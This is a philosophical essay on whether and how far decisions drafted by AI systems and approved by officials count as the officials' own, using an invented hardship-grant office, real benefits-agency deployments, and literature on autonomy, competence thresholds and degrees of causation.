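# Degrees and thresholds of human contribution to decisions made with AI

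## The question and five test cases

When a person and an AI system produce a decision together, one can ask how much of the decision is the person's and, separately, whether the person did enough for it to be theirs at all. Someone might show that an official supplied a tenth of a ruling and still not know whether a tenth is enough. Philosophers of action, copyright lawyers and researchers on human-computer interaction have all worked on versions of the problem, mostly independently. It has also become a practical problem because public agencies have begun to use AI systems that draft rulings for an official to sign.

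The example throughout is an invented benefits office where people in sudden money trouble apply for hardship grants. An AI system reads each file and drafts a decision with an outcome (grant or refuse), an amount, a duration, conditions and reasons. For a tenant who fell ill and got behind on rent, the draft might grant $900 over three months if the landlord confirms the arrears, with two paragraphs on why her income is below the office's policy limit.

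Five officers work with this system in different ways. The **stamper** approves every draft unread. The **checker** studies each file before opening the draft, reaches the same view independently and approves it. The **editor** reads the drafts and changes only the amount, in one case in ten. The **selector** receives four drafts for each case and picks one. The **rule-writer** wrote the policy that the system applies and sees no individual cases; in that branch of the office, the drafts go out unsigned.

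The question in each case is whether the decision about the tenant's rent is the person's own, and to what extent. The stamper put their name to the decision but could not say what it was. The checker wrote none of the letter but would have written much the same one. The editor clearly contributed in the tenth case, though what they contributed in the other nine is less clear. The selector had a real choice, among options that somebody or something else had set out. The rule-writer decided what counts as hardship but has never heard of the tenant. The tenant would usually get an identical letter from the stamper, the checker and the editor, so she cannot tell from it whose decision it was. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, makes the same observation about joint work in general: a person may write every sentence while the system sets the angle, or a system may write most of the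 text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed.

### Offices that already work this way

Nevada's employment agency has come close to the invented office by adopting a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a process in which the tool reviews the material from the appeal hearing, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling, which a referee must approve. Officials said that the tool could do in five minutes what had taken between ten minutes and several hours, and that the human review could add ten to thirty minutes. The contract required the tool to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. A referee who corrected the remaining tenth would intervene about as often as the editor does.

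Whether Nevada's referees are checkers, editors or stampers depends on what they do with those ten to thirty minutes. Michele Evermore, a former US Labor Department official quoted in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, worried about staff who "just have to check a box" while under pressure to clear a backlog. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent recalls lawsuits against the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna over automated tools for denying claims, where, by the column's account, human review meant doctors averaging 1.2 seconds per denial, which would make them stampers. The difference matters legally in Nevada because, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes, a district court that hears a further appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. That rule makes most sense if the referee exercised some judgment.

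*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial relevant to selectors and editors. Eight of Colorado's unemployment adjudicators worked through past claims, some weeks with an AI tool and some weeks without. With the tool, an adjudicator chose among topics suggested by one model, and a second model drafted follow-up questions for the claimant or the employer, which the adjudicator could reword, delete or add to. The parallel is only partial, because the adjudicators were editing questions rather than rulings. All eight said it was important to edit the drafts. On average they finished only four seconds sooner with the tool than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that an editor can keep much of a text and still spend as long on it as on writing one from scratch.

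The closest counterpart to the rule-writer is in South Africa, where the social security agency launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and used an automated system to vet applicants. The High Court found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Whoever sets the criteria for such a system contributes to every refusal without having to read any of them.

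### Joint decisions, contributions and authorship

A decision is *jointly produced* when at least one person and at least one AI system have each contributed to it. A *contribution* is whatever a party did that helped to produce the decision or fix its content. The definition says "or" because a party can do one without the other. The stamper helps to produce every decision, because nothing leaves that desk without the stamp, but doesn't fix the content of any of them. The rule-writer fixes much of the content of every decision but does nothing on the day to bring any of them about.

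This is a broad notion. In Britain, the Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth reported in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) that its caseworkers now find an AI-written summary on top of each referral. If the summary affects what a caseworker concludes, the decision is jointly produced, even though the system drafted no decision. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, uses a narrower notion, "creative contribution", meaning the ideas, decisions and judgments through which a human or an AI shapes what the work becomes. By that definition, the stamper would probably contribute nothing.

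A person has *authorship* of a decision when it counts as theirs. What makes it count as theirs is in dispute, so this definition leaves that open. Philosophers have long argued about a closely related question, which is what makes a motive a person's own and not just something that pushes them about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts the main answers. Some philosophers look to whether the person endorses the motive, others to whether the person responds to the reasons there actually are, and others to whether the person can assess the motive by their own reasoning. A fourth group holds that no motive is truly ours if causes outside our control determined it. The choice between these answers could decide whether the stamper's decisions count as the stamper's own, since the stamper may well endorse every draft in bulk while responding to no reason in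 any file.

The benefits office is an easier case than a single mind in one respect, because the draft and the officer are clearly separate. Within a single mind, it is hard to tell who is governing whom. The encyclopedia contrasts this with an army that dictates to a president which laws to approve, where anybody can see that there are two parties. In the office, it is still hard to say what the officer must do with the draft.

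Some writers build a demanding standard into the definition of authorship. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint by an independent researcher, reserves "authorship" for the answerable exercise of judgment over the standards that a decision depends on. Walton's example is a recruiter who works from an AI-ranked shortlist. The recruiter can override the ranking at any moment but has adopted the system's definition of a "high performer" without examining it. On Walton's account, the recruiter has control without authorship. The example is good, but Walton's definition would decide several of the five cases before anyone had looked at them. The checker, who takes the policy as given, might fail Walton's test, and so might an official in 1980 who applied somebody else's policy by hand.

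### Responsibility, liability, credit and the feeling of ownership

People ordinarily associate authorship with several other things, including responsibility, and their judgments of these tend to rise and fall together. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), Formosa and colleagues found that people attributed less authorship and less responsibility to creators who had more outside help, and that this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was an AI. Still, each of these things can be separated from authorship.

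*Moral responsibility* comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* describes Gary Watson's distinction between attributability, where conduct reflects what a person values, and accountability, where others may make demands of the person and respond adversely when the person fails to meet them. Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* treats attributability as necessary for blame and leaves room for further conditions, such as knowing what one is doing. If the tenant forged her medical letter so well that no careful reader would have noticed, and the checker approved the grant, the checker is not to blame for that decision, even if it is entirely the checker's own.

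The stamper's case raises the converse problem. Stamping refusals without reading them is the stamper's own act, and a blameworthy one. But that alone does not make the refusals the stamper's decisions, since a person can be at fault for letting through a decision they did not make.

Philosophers known as attributionists reject the gap between attributability and accountability. They hold that if conduct is attributable to someone, that is enough to hold them accountable for it. Using separate words for authorship and responsibility keeps the choice of terms from settling this dispute, but it doesn't refute the attributionists.

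*Legal liability* can fall on someone who took no part in a decision. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) proposes that, in high-impact fields, the law should stop trying to trace which party caused what. More of the liability would instead fall on the organizations that deploy AI systems and, without proof of fault, on the systems' developers, because these parties control design and deployment. Under this rule, the benefits agency might have to compensate an applicant whose grant the editor had wrongly cut, but that would not make the agency's director the author of the cut.

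People can lose *credit* for their work even when their authorship is secure. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI to draft, summarize and translate but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigor. Such a journalist may understand and stand behind every line of a story and still lose respect for it if the use of AI is discovered. Ye compares this case with that of a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections without being able to defend them. The reviewer remains formally responsible for the judgment, though no one owns it.

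That leaves the *feeling of ownership*, the sense that a thing is "mine". In two studies with 30 and 96 participants, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had written for them, but did not publicly declare the AI as its author either. The ownership people feel can therefore differ from the authorship they declare, and neither has to match what they contributed. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* describes facilitated communication, in which a helper holds the hand of a person with a condition that impairs speech at a keyboard. Facilitators turned out to be controlling what their clients typed without realizing it, though how far they did so is contested. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found the linguistic imprint of both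 client and facilitator in such texts, and rejected the view that the facilitator is the only author. On either account, the facilitators shaped the text, and those who did so without realizing it had no feeling of having done it.

The reverse case, feeling ownership without authorship, is harder to establish than it once seemed. In the first "choice blindness" experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and in some trials the experimenter handed them the other photograph as their choice. They pointed out the swap in only 13% of those trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computerized versions with 64 participants and found that their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported a swap. Many participants had noticed and kept quiet.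 The experiments may therefore reveal more about what people are willing to defend aloud than about what they feel is theirs. They are still a warning for the office, because a stamper called before a tribunal could read the draft that morning and give excellent reasons for it.

### Degrees, minimums and measures

Authorship might be structured in three ways. On the *graded view*, authorship comes in degrees, and no minimum matters in itself. On the *threshold view*, a decision is a person's only if their contribution reaches a minimum, and contributing more than that does not make it more theirs. On the *mixed view*, there is a minimum, and above it authorship comes in degrees.

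ArtSplit, a mock-up designed for *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) to provoke discussion about ownership, illustrates the graded view. In one version, an artist who has made an image with an AI generator sees a breakdown of 45% for the artist (30 points for prompting and 15 for refinement) and 55% for the AI. The display doesn't indicate whether 45% makes the picture the artist's. Someone who holds the threshold view will think that is the only thing worth knowing, while someone who holds the graded view will not miss it.

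Either way, one needs to know what to count, and there are four main candidates. *Causal share* is the portion of the decision's production credited to the person as one of its causes. *Counterfactual dependence* holds when the decision would have been different if the person's part had been different. The *unique human contribution* is the share of all the variation in decisions, across a whole run of cases, that the machine's output leaves unexplained. Control over the *features that matter* depends on whether the person settled the aspects by which a decision is properly judged, such as its outcome, amount or reasons. Courts and copyright offices already have to draw a working line for texts and images under the *human-authorship requirement*, the rule that copyright protects only what a human being created.

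## Degree, minimum or both: how authorship could be structured

Suppose for now that a single number, c, measures how much an officer contributed to a decision, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Each of the three views is then a function of c that gives a second number, A, which measures how far the decision is the officer's own.

- On the graded view, A rises with c from the very bottom. The simplest version is A = c, though any curve that keeps climbing from 0 to 1 would do.
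- On the threshold view, there is a minimum, t. A is 0 when c is below t, and 1 when c is at t or above it.
- On the mixed view, A is 0 when c is below t, and A = c from there on.

As graphs, these are a slope, a step, and a step followed by a slope.

The choice between them could change how an office should use its staff. Suppose 100 drafts arrive and the officers have 1,000 minutes to spend on them. Forty minutes' work on a file counts as a full contribution, so 20 minutes gives c = 0.5, and the minimum is also 0.5. The table shows the total of A over all 100 files.

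| How the office spends 1,000 minutes | Graded | Threshold | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on each of 100 files | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes on each of 50 files | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 40 minutes on each of 25 files | 25 | 25 | 25 |

On the straight-line version of the graded view, how the office spreads its time doesn't matter. On the threshold view, ten minutes per file is entirely wasted, and the office should give half its files the 20-minute minimum and let the rest go out without a human author. On the mixed view, ten minutes per file is also wasted, but there is no advantage in stopping at 20. Nobody would run an office to maximize total authorship. Still, the ten to thirty minutes that Nevada's officials expected a review to add would fall on both sides of this invented 20-minute line, so the structure of authorship could matter there as much as the amount of work.

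### The argument for degrees

The argument for degrees has three premises: contribution varies continuously, authorship depends only on contribution, and a tiny change in contribution never takes someone from no authorship to full authorship.

A long row of officers can illustrate how these premises work together. The officer at the left end played no part in a decision, so it is not theirs at all, while the officer at the right end made all of it, so it is entirely theirs. Each officer contributed slightly more than the neighbor on the left. If authorship had only two values, it would have to change between two neighbors who did almost exactly the same thing. The premise about tiny changes rules that out, so there must be values in between.

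Whether contribution varies continuously depends on the measure. Minutes spent on a file vary almost continuously, and so does the proportion of a year's drafts that the editor changes. But a single decision allows only a few distinct choices. The officer either reverses a refusal or lets it stand, and the selector picks one draft of four. Some philosophers also deny that one cause can contribute more to an outcome than another. If they are right, at least one measure of contribution does not come in degrees.

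The stamper and the checker are a problem for the claim that authorship depends only on contribution. Both click "approve" on a draft they have not altered. If contribution covers only what changed the letter or sent it out, they contributed equally, so the decision is equally theirs, which few people would accept. Someone who thinks approval counts will say that the checker approved of this particular decision, while the stamper approved of a pile of them. Someone who thinks role counts can point to a cleaner who accidentally hits the "approve" key while dusting. The cleaner affects the letter in the same way as the stamper, but nobody would call the refusal the cleaner's decision.

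A defender of the argument can widen "contribution" to include the checker's study of the file, the approval and the office held. That preserves the claim that authorship depends only on contribution, but contribution then no longer varies continuously, because a person either holds the office or doesn't. It is hard to find a meaning of "contribution" that makes both premises defensible.

The premise about tiny changes resembles one in the sorites paradox, which starts from the premises that one grain of sand is not a heap and that adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Applied repeatedly, these premises imply that a million grains are not a heap either. One response is to say that being a heap comes in degrees, and the argument for degrees extends that response to authorship. But some philosophers hold that there is a sharp boundary which nobody can locate,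 and others that there are many acceptable boundaries and usage never settled on one of them. If either group is right about "hers", the row of officers is compatible with a threshold view. There will be awkward cases in the middle, and everybody well to the right of them will be an author to the same extent.

An applicant whose income is one dollar over the limit for a benefit gets nothing, because the policy sets the cutoff there. So the premise that a tiny change can't make all the difference fails wherever people have set a cutoff, and the dispute is partly about whether people also decide what counts as authorship.

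Even if all three premises are granted, they show only that authorship can take values between none and all, which is weaker than the graded view. A function that stays at 0 until c reaches 0.3 and then climbs smoothly to 1 has no jump, but it still has a minimum. So does one that climbs from 0 to 1 between c = 0.49 and c = 0.51, which in practice nobody could tell from a step. The graded view also requires that every bit of contribution brings some authorship. The stamper is the natural test of that claim, because whether someone accepts it depends on whether they think the tenant's refusal is very slightly the stamper's decision or not the stamper's at all.

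### The argument for a minimum

The argument for a minimum is that authorship has all-or-nothing consequences in an office. An officer either signs a decision or doesn't. The same is true of whether the tenant can demand reasons from a particular officer, and whether there is a person to whom she can appeal for a second look. These consequences depend on authorship, because the officer signs and answers for the decision as its author. So, the argument goes, there must be a point at which authorship begins.

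In the invented office, signatures don't match authorship. The stamper signs everything without reading it, and nobody signs the letters that go out under the rule-writer's policy. A defender can answer that a signature is a claim to authorship, and that the stamper's is false. This is plausible, and it explains why people object to stamping. The argument then rests on the idea that signing and being answerable *ought* to go with authorship, even where they currently don't.

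The more damaging reply is that a practice can draw a sharp line even when the basis for it varies by degree. People mature gradually, but the law has to set an age at which they may sign a contract. When Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, nobody thought that young people had suddenly begun to mature three years earlier. Similarly, an agency could usefully require an officer to spend 20 minutes on a file before signing, even though reaching 20 minutes would not change whose decision it was. All-or-nothing consequences are therefore poor evidence that the basis for them is all-or-nothing too.

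To resist this reply, the defender of a minimum needs a line that matters in itself even though the feature it depends on varies by degree. The political philosopher John Rawls described such a line when he tried to explain how people could have an equal claim to justice although the moral capacities on which that claim rests differ from person to person. He used the example of a circle. Suppose the points inside it are those for which x² + y² is less than 1. The point (0.7, 0.7), with a sum of 0.98, is almost at the edge, but it is inside the circle just as much as the center is. The point (0.8, 0.7), with a sum of 1.13, is outside. Rawls called being inside the circle a *range property*, meaning that whether a thing has it depends on features that vary, but everything that has it has it equally. If authorship works like this, the editor and the checker could have equal authorship of their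 decisions although the editor contributed less.

This shows that the threshold view is coherent, but not that it is true. It still needs a reason why differences in contribution above the threshold don't matter. For authorship, the reason might be that the tenant is owed somebody who knows her case and can explain and reconsider the outcome. Once an officer can do that, further work on the file may improve the decision, but it doesn't make the officer any more its author. On this reasoning, the minimum is the point at which an officer becomes able to answer for the decision, and the stamper falls below it.

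The mixed view combines the strengths of both arguments, and company shares have the same structure. One share makes somebody a shareholder as fully as a thousand would, but votes and dividends rise with the number held. Research journals similarly set a minimum for being named as an author and leave the order of names to indicate who did more. In the office, the mixed view allows the stamper to have no part in the authorship of a refusal and the checker to have a larger part than the editor. The drawback is an oddity in the function, since going from c = 0.1 to c = 0.2 adds nothing while going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds a tenth. The best defense is probably that some work counts only in combination with other work. An officer who has read a third of a file may not grasp the case at all, but after reading all of it can go on to understand it better.

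### "Tall" and "wet"

We can roughly check which of these structures people have in mind by looking at how they use words. In linguistics, a word is *gradable* if it allows for more and less, as "tall" does but "two-legged" doesn't. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, classify gradable words by whether their scale has an end point and by whether the standard for using them is absolute or depends on context.

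"Tall" and "small" have open scales, and their standards shift with what is being compared. In an example from course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a small asteroid is small only *for an asteroid*. But a countertop needs only a minimal amount of water on it to be wet, whatever it is compared with. A linguistics handout from Stanford University groups "wet" with "bent", "impure" and "visible", whose scales have a minimum. The scales for "dry", "pure" and "full" have a maximum.

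If "hers" works like "tall", every contribution has a place on the scale and any cut-off depends on the comparison group. A decision might count as an officer's own by the standards of an office full of stampers but not by those of a court. This suits the graded view. If "hers" works like "wet", any human contribution is enough, and more contribution makes the decision more hers. That is a mixed view with its minimum just above zero, and the stamper meets that minimum because stamping is a contribution. If "hers" works like "pure", a decision made with an AI system is never anybody's, because the system contributed to it.

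Linguists test whether a scale has end points by trying out modifiers. "Completely full" sounds natural and "completely tall" doesn't. "Entirely hers" and "partly hers" both sound natural, which suggests a scale with ends. But these phrases may describe a share of the thing rather than a degree of authorship. A house can be half hers without her being half an owner. The tests are also fallible. By one of them, "cheap" has no natural end point, although nothing is cheaper than free. Still, the comparison shows that a minimum high enough to exclude the stamper can't come from the bottom of the scale, as the minimum for "wet" does, so somebody has to give a reason for setting it higher.

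### The precedent of mental competence

Bioethicists have spent decades on the closely parallel problem of when a patient is competent to decide about treatment. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) lists the relevant abilities, which include telling the options apart, understanding their main consequences and evaluating those consequences by one's own values. Everybody has these abilities to a greater or lesser degree, but a doctor needs to know whether to ask this patient for consent or turn to somebody else. Competence therefore acts as a gate, a metaphor that *Patients' Decision-Making Competence* (Schöne-Seifert, 2017) credits to Faden and Beauchamp.

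Something can come in degrees and also have a threshold. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, argues that a threshold requires degrees. One can set a minimum height for counting as tall, but not a threshold for having two legs. For den Hartogh, degrees and thresholds also call for different kinds of judgment. How much a patient understands is a matter of fact, while whether that is enough is a judgment about what we should allow.

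Daniel Wikler gave the classic defense of a fixed line in 1979. *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas 2020) summarizes his argument. Wikler accepted that intelligence lies on a continuum but held that any given task requires a certain level of it, and that differences above or below that level don't affect whether someone is competent at the task. He argued that people of normal intelligence can all perform the tasks that modern life sets its citizens, so they are equally equipped to run their own lives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted the argument, writing that above the threshold people "are deemed no more competent (qualified) than the others" at living by their own values. This is a pure threshold view, with the same structure as Rawls's circle. Lawlor objects to Wikler's choice of scale because intelligence is only one part of competence.

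Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, agreed that there is a threshold for competence but argued that it should vary with the risk. Course notes from Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient* set out their reasoning. An assessor can make the mistake of letting a confused patient come to harm or of overruling a capable one. A higher threshold prevents more harm but overrules more capable patients. When a mistake would be grave and likely, preventing harm matters more, so the threshold should rise. A patient might then need more competence to refuse a life-saving treatment than to accept it. Buchanan and Brock argued that such a standard fits how we judge competence elsewhere, fits the law and the practical demands of informed consent, limits findings of incompetence to particular decisions, and balances a patient's welfare against their right to choose.

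Some psychiatrists already work this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a different assessor, a psychiatrist, found that she had capacity. The two assessors may simply have disagreed, but the new information was about the food rather than her mind.

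The best-known objection to a moving threshold is that a patient could be competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse the same one. The philosopher John Harris called that idea "palpable nonsense". Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, treat the two answers as the same kind of decision, because both require understanding the same information. Lawlor replies with Eddie Izzard's joke about a polite inquisitor who offers the choice "cake or death?" The decision is easy whichever way one answers, but the consequences differ, and it is coherent to demand more competence of somebody who answers "death". Den Hartogh thinks the objection is partly right. Having authority over a choice means that one's answer counts whatever it is, so a patient who lacks the authority to refuse also lacks the authority to accept. But the stakes can still raise the level of competence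 required for the choice as a whole.

The moving line, which requires more of an officer when more depends on the decision, is a poor fit for authorship. Suppose the editor gives five minutes each to two drafts, one refusing $50 for a bus pass and the other refusing the $900 that would keep the tenant in her home. If the minimum rose with the stakes, the bus pass refusal could count as the editor's decision while the rent refusal did not, although the editor did exactly the same for both. A careless decision would then be easier to disown the more harm it does. Spending only five minutes on a decision about somebody's home is a bad way to make it, and the editor would have a poor excuse in claiming that the decision was not really theirs.

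Lawlor separates how difficult a decision is from how much is at stake. The rent case may also be more complicated, so that five minutes covers less of it, but that concerns only its difficulty. Lawlor also distinguishes setting a higher standard from checking more carefully that somebody has met it. An agency can require better proof that an officer studied the rent file, such as a written note of reasons, without assuming that authorship itself takes more study when rent is involved.

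The stakes should affect whether the agency lets the decision stand. Den Hartogh reaches a similar conclusion about patients. Some writers, including Culver and Gert, keep the standard of competence fixed but allow doctors to overrule certain competent patients to protect them from harm. Others build the risk into the standard of competence. Both groups end up recognizing the same choices for the same reasons, and den Hartogh concludes that it would be clearer to drop the yes-or-no question of whether a patient is "competent" and ask directly whether the patient's decision should stand. Ability would then be one consideration alongside risk, the patient's own values and how invasive it would be to overrule the patient.

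Defenders of a fixed line face a further difficulty, which applies more directly to authorship. Den Hartogh argues that if self-government were all that mattered, a patient would only need to be able to tell the options apart and pick one, so any stricter requirement must rest on some other value. Similarly, if contribution were all that mattered to authorship, any contribution would be enough. Anyone who sets a higher minimum wants something more from an author, perhaps the ability to explain the decision, and should say what it is.

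The precedent has limits. Patients have a claim to decide because the life is their own, and much of the debate is about how far others may interfere with it. The officer decides about somebody else's rent, with authority that comes from being appointed, so there is no comparable reason to give an officer who merely stamps a decision the benefit of the doubt.

### More than one scale

The discussion so far has assumed that contribution is a single number. In the debate about competence, den Hartogh places patients on one scale only by presuming that their abilities are "roughly commensurable", meaning they can be measured against each other. That presumption seems doubtful for the officers, because examining a case differs in kind from shaping the content of a decision.

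Suppose there are just two dimensions, how much of the content an officer settled and how closely the officer examined the case. The editor scores 0.1 for content and 0.9 for examination, and the selector scores 0.5 and 0.3. If the two dimensions have equal weight, the editor leads by 0.5 to 0.4. If content weighs three times as much as examination, the selector leads by 0.45 to 0.3. Without agreed weights, we can safely rank one officer above another only if that officer is ahead on one dimension and not behind on the other, as the checker is compared with the stamper.

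There may also be more than one minimum. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that "competence" has been used as the test for two rights that have different requirements. Their invented patient, Medhi, has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. Under the standard American test, a patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the information, appreciate what it means for them and reason about the options. Medhi can't remember the difference between blood and plasma long enough to compare donating them, so he fails, and somebody else would have to authorize his blood donation. That seems too strict. But a more lenient test, which asks only whether he can still value things, would let him enroll in an early drug trial that he wrongly believes will cure his leukemia. Bromwich and Millum propose that the capacity to value gives a person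 the power to consent, while protection from being overruled for one's own good requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. Authorship may also have two minimums. An officer might contribute enough to a decision to owe the tenant an explanation, but too little to deserve any credit if the decision was a good one.

Having several dimensions is harder on the graded view than on the threshold view, because degrees need a single quantity while a threshold needs only a boundary, such as Rawls's circle, which already had two dimensions. Lawlor's claim that a threshold implies a scale still holds more loosely, since a boundary may run across several scales at once. But somebody has to decide the boundary's shape. The American competence test sets a separate requirement for each ability, so a patient who reasons very well but can't communicate a choice still fails.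 Den Hartogh's approach to authority lets a surplus on one dimension make up for a shortfall on another. The rule-writer, who settled much of the content of the tenant's refusal but never saw her file, could be one of the refusal's authors if the boundary allows that kind of trade, but not if it requires some examination of the case.

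## Causal share: whether one contributor can cause more than another

The most obvious way to put a number on an officer's contribution is to ask how much of the decision the officer caused. People often talk as if each cause had a share in the outcome. Historians argue about whether nationalism did more than militarism to bring about the First World War, and a court may have to decide how much drink contributed to a crash and how much rain did. But some lawyers and philosophers hold that a thing either caused an outcome or didn't, in which case there would be no shares to measure.

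### Contributing to a single effect

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing different ideas. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, points out that "more of a cause" can mean having caused a larger part of something. If one company breaks a £100 contract with you and another breaks a £400 contract, the second caused most of your £500 loss. The phrase can also mean having made a larger difference. If Europe would have had a shorter war without its rigid mobilization timetables, but no war at all without its imperial ambitions, then the imperial ambitions made the larger difference.

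Neither idea covers Kaiserman's main example, a committee of four in which the chair has two votes and everybody else has one. They vote unanimously not to replace some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. The injury doesn't come in four parts, and no one member's vote made a difference, since the motion would have passed without it. Kaiserman thinks the chair still contributed more to the injury than the others did.

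To explain how, Kaiserman compares causing with surrounding. Alice and Bob can surround a tree by joining hands around it. Neither surrounds it alone, and nobody can surround a tree "a lot". But if Alice has longer arms than Bob, she contributes more to the surrounding. In the same way, a group of events either causes an effect or doesn't, but the events in the group can contribute to different extents. Kaiserman adds that, likewise, somebody who supplied most of the ideas for a book contributed a lot to authoring it, even if they wrote no part of it by themselves.

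Events cause an effect E together, on this account, only if they jointly make E certain and no smaller selection of them would. An event's share is then a matter of how close it came to bringing about E alone. If the events are C₁ to Cₙ, and P(E | C₁) is the probability of E given C₁, then

share of C₁ = P(E | C₁) ÷ [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

Suppose a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, and you get both. Your chance of winning was 1/2 given the six and 1/6 given the heads. The six therefore gets three quarters of the credit and the heads one quarter. When two independent events are both needed, the formula always gives more credit to the rarer one.

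The committee is more complicated, because the motion needed three of the five votes and four groups could have supplied them: the chair with any one colleague, or the three colleagues without the chair. Suppose each member has an even chance of voting in favor. If the chair votes in favor, the motion fails only when all three others oppose it, so it passes with probability 0.875. If an ordinary member votes in favor, the probability is 0.625. When the chair is paired with one colleague, the chair's share is 0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.625), or about 0.58, and the colleague's is about 0.42. In the group without the chair, each member's share is a third. An ordinary member therefore has two different shares in the same injury, and the formula has no rule for combining them.

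On Kaiserman's account, the shares depend on which factors count as causes and which as background. If drink and rain were the only causes of a crash, drink might get 0.6, but it would get much less if the design of the tires and the slope of the road counted as causes too. An officer's share likewise falls if we count the policy, the tenant's application form and the system's training as causes. Kaiserman also admits that the formula as it stands gives the wrong shares when causes are correlated for some outside reason. If three members of the committee are more inclined to vote yes in summer and the fourth in winter, the winter voter gets a smaller share for an equal vote. The judgments of an officer and an AI system that read the same file are correlated in this way, because a strong application makes both more likely to favor a grant.

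### Counting the groups that need you

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, derive degrees by counting. They start with a test that legal theorists use to decide whether something was a cause at all. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary or sufficient, but each belongs to a pair that was sufficient and would not have been without that walker. Each walker is therefore a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS), which the test counts as a cause.

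An action either passes this test or fails it, but causal contribution can still come in degrees because an action may pass many times. Braham and van Hees count the sufficient sets that would no longer be sufficient without a given person's action, then divide that count by the sum of everyone's counts. In Kaiserman's committee, the chair is necessary to six such sets and each of the other members to two, so the chair's share is 6/12 and each other member's is 2/12.

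A contributor's causal share depends on which sets of contributors we count. Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five in which the first member can carry a motion alone, while the other four can carry it only if at least three of them agree. Everybody votes in favor. If we count only sets that can carry the motion but would fail without any one of their members, the first member appears in one set and each of the others in three. This gives the most powerful member 1/13 and each of the rest 3/13. Because this is absurd, Braham and van Hees also count sets with unneeded members, as long as the set would fail without the member whose share is being measured. The first member then gets 11/23 and each of the others 3/23.

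When every contribution is needed, Braham and van Hees's measure assigns equal causal shares, regardless of the size of each contribution. If a motion requires 51 votes and passes because one member casts 35 and another casts 20, each member gets a half share. Braham and van Hees accept this result because neither member could have passed the motion without the other. Kaiserman considers it a defect, because the measure would also assign equal shares to the driver's drinking and the rain in every crash that required both.

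Braham and van Hees also had to decide what counts as one contribution. Suppose three firms each pour a different poison into a river, and any one of the poisons would have killed the fish. Each firm gets a third of the causal share. If one firm then buys another and pours in both poisons, counting by firm gives the two remaining firms half each, even though the same poisons went into the river. Braham and van Hees therefore count each firm's separate actions, which gives the merged firm two thirds. The same question arises when an agency's drafting tool chains several models together, as the one in Colorado's trial did. If every model counts as a separate action, the officer's share falls each time an engineer splits one model into two, even though the officer does the same work.

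### Whether graded causation is an illusion

*More of a Cause?* (Sartorio 2020) argues that causation only appears to come in degrees, which raises the question of whether the several available measures of causal share measure anything. The argument rests on two criteria for ranking causes that both sound right. The first is how close a cause came to being *sufficient* for the outcome, meaning enough to produce it. The second is how close it came to being *necessary*, meaning that the outcome could not have happened without it. These criteria can rank the same causes in opposite orders.

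*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* gives the example of a bean dish. The dish needs a lot of beans, but any kind will do, and you happen to use black ones. It also needs a little cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The black beans contributed more to the dish if we measure by closeness to sufficiency, but the cilantro contributed more if we measure by closeness to necessity. Sartorio sees no principled way to say which contributed more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense, because being a cause means combining with other causes, which doesn't come in amounts.

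Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that this conclusion is premature. Utilitarians and Kantians often disagree about which action is right, but hardly anybody infers that rightness is an illusion. Rival theories of causation also disagree about whether some things are causes at all, and philosophers haven't given up on causation. Demirtas adds that giving up degrees would mean losing natural judgments and useful questions. If one person pours seven gallons into a tank that needs ten and another pours three, it is natural to say that the first contributed more, although both were needed. A town that wants fewer accidents has good reason to ask whether bad roads or bad driving contributes more to them.

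The comparison with ethics isn't quite fair to Sartorio. A utilitarian thinks the Kantian is mistaken, but a cook can agree that the beans contributed more in one way and the cilantro more in another. Still, that seems to be a reason to believe in two quantities rather than none.

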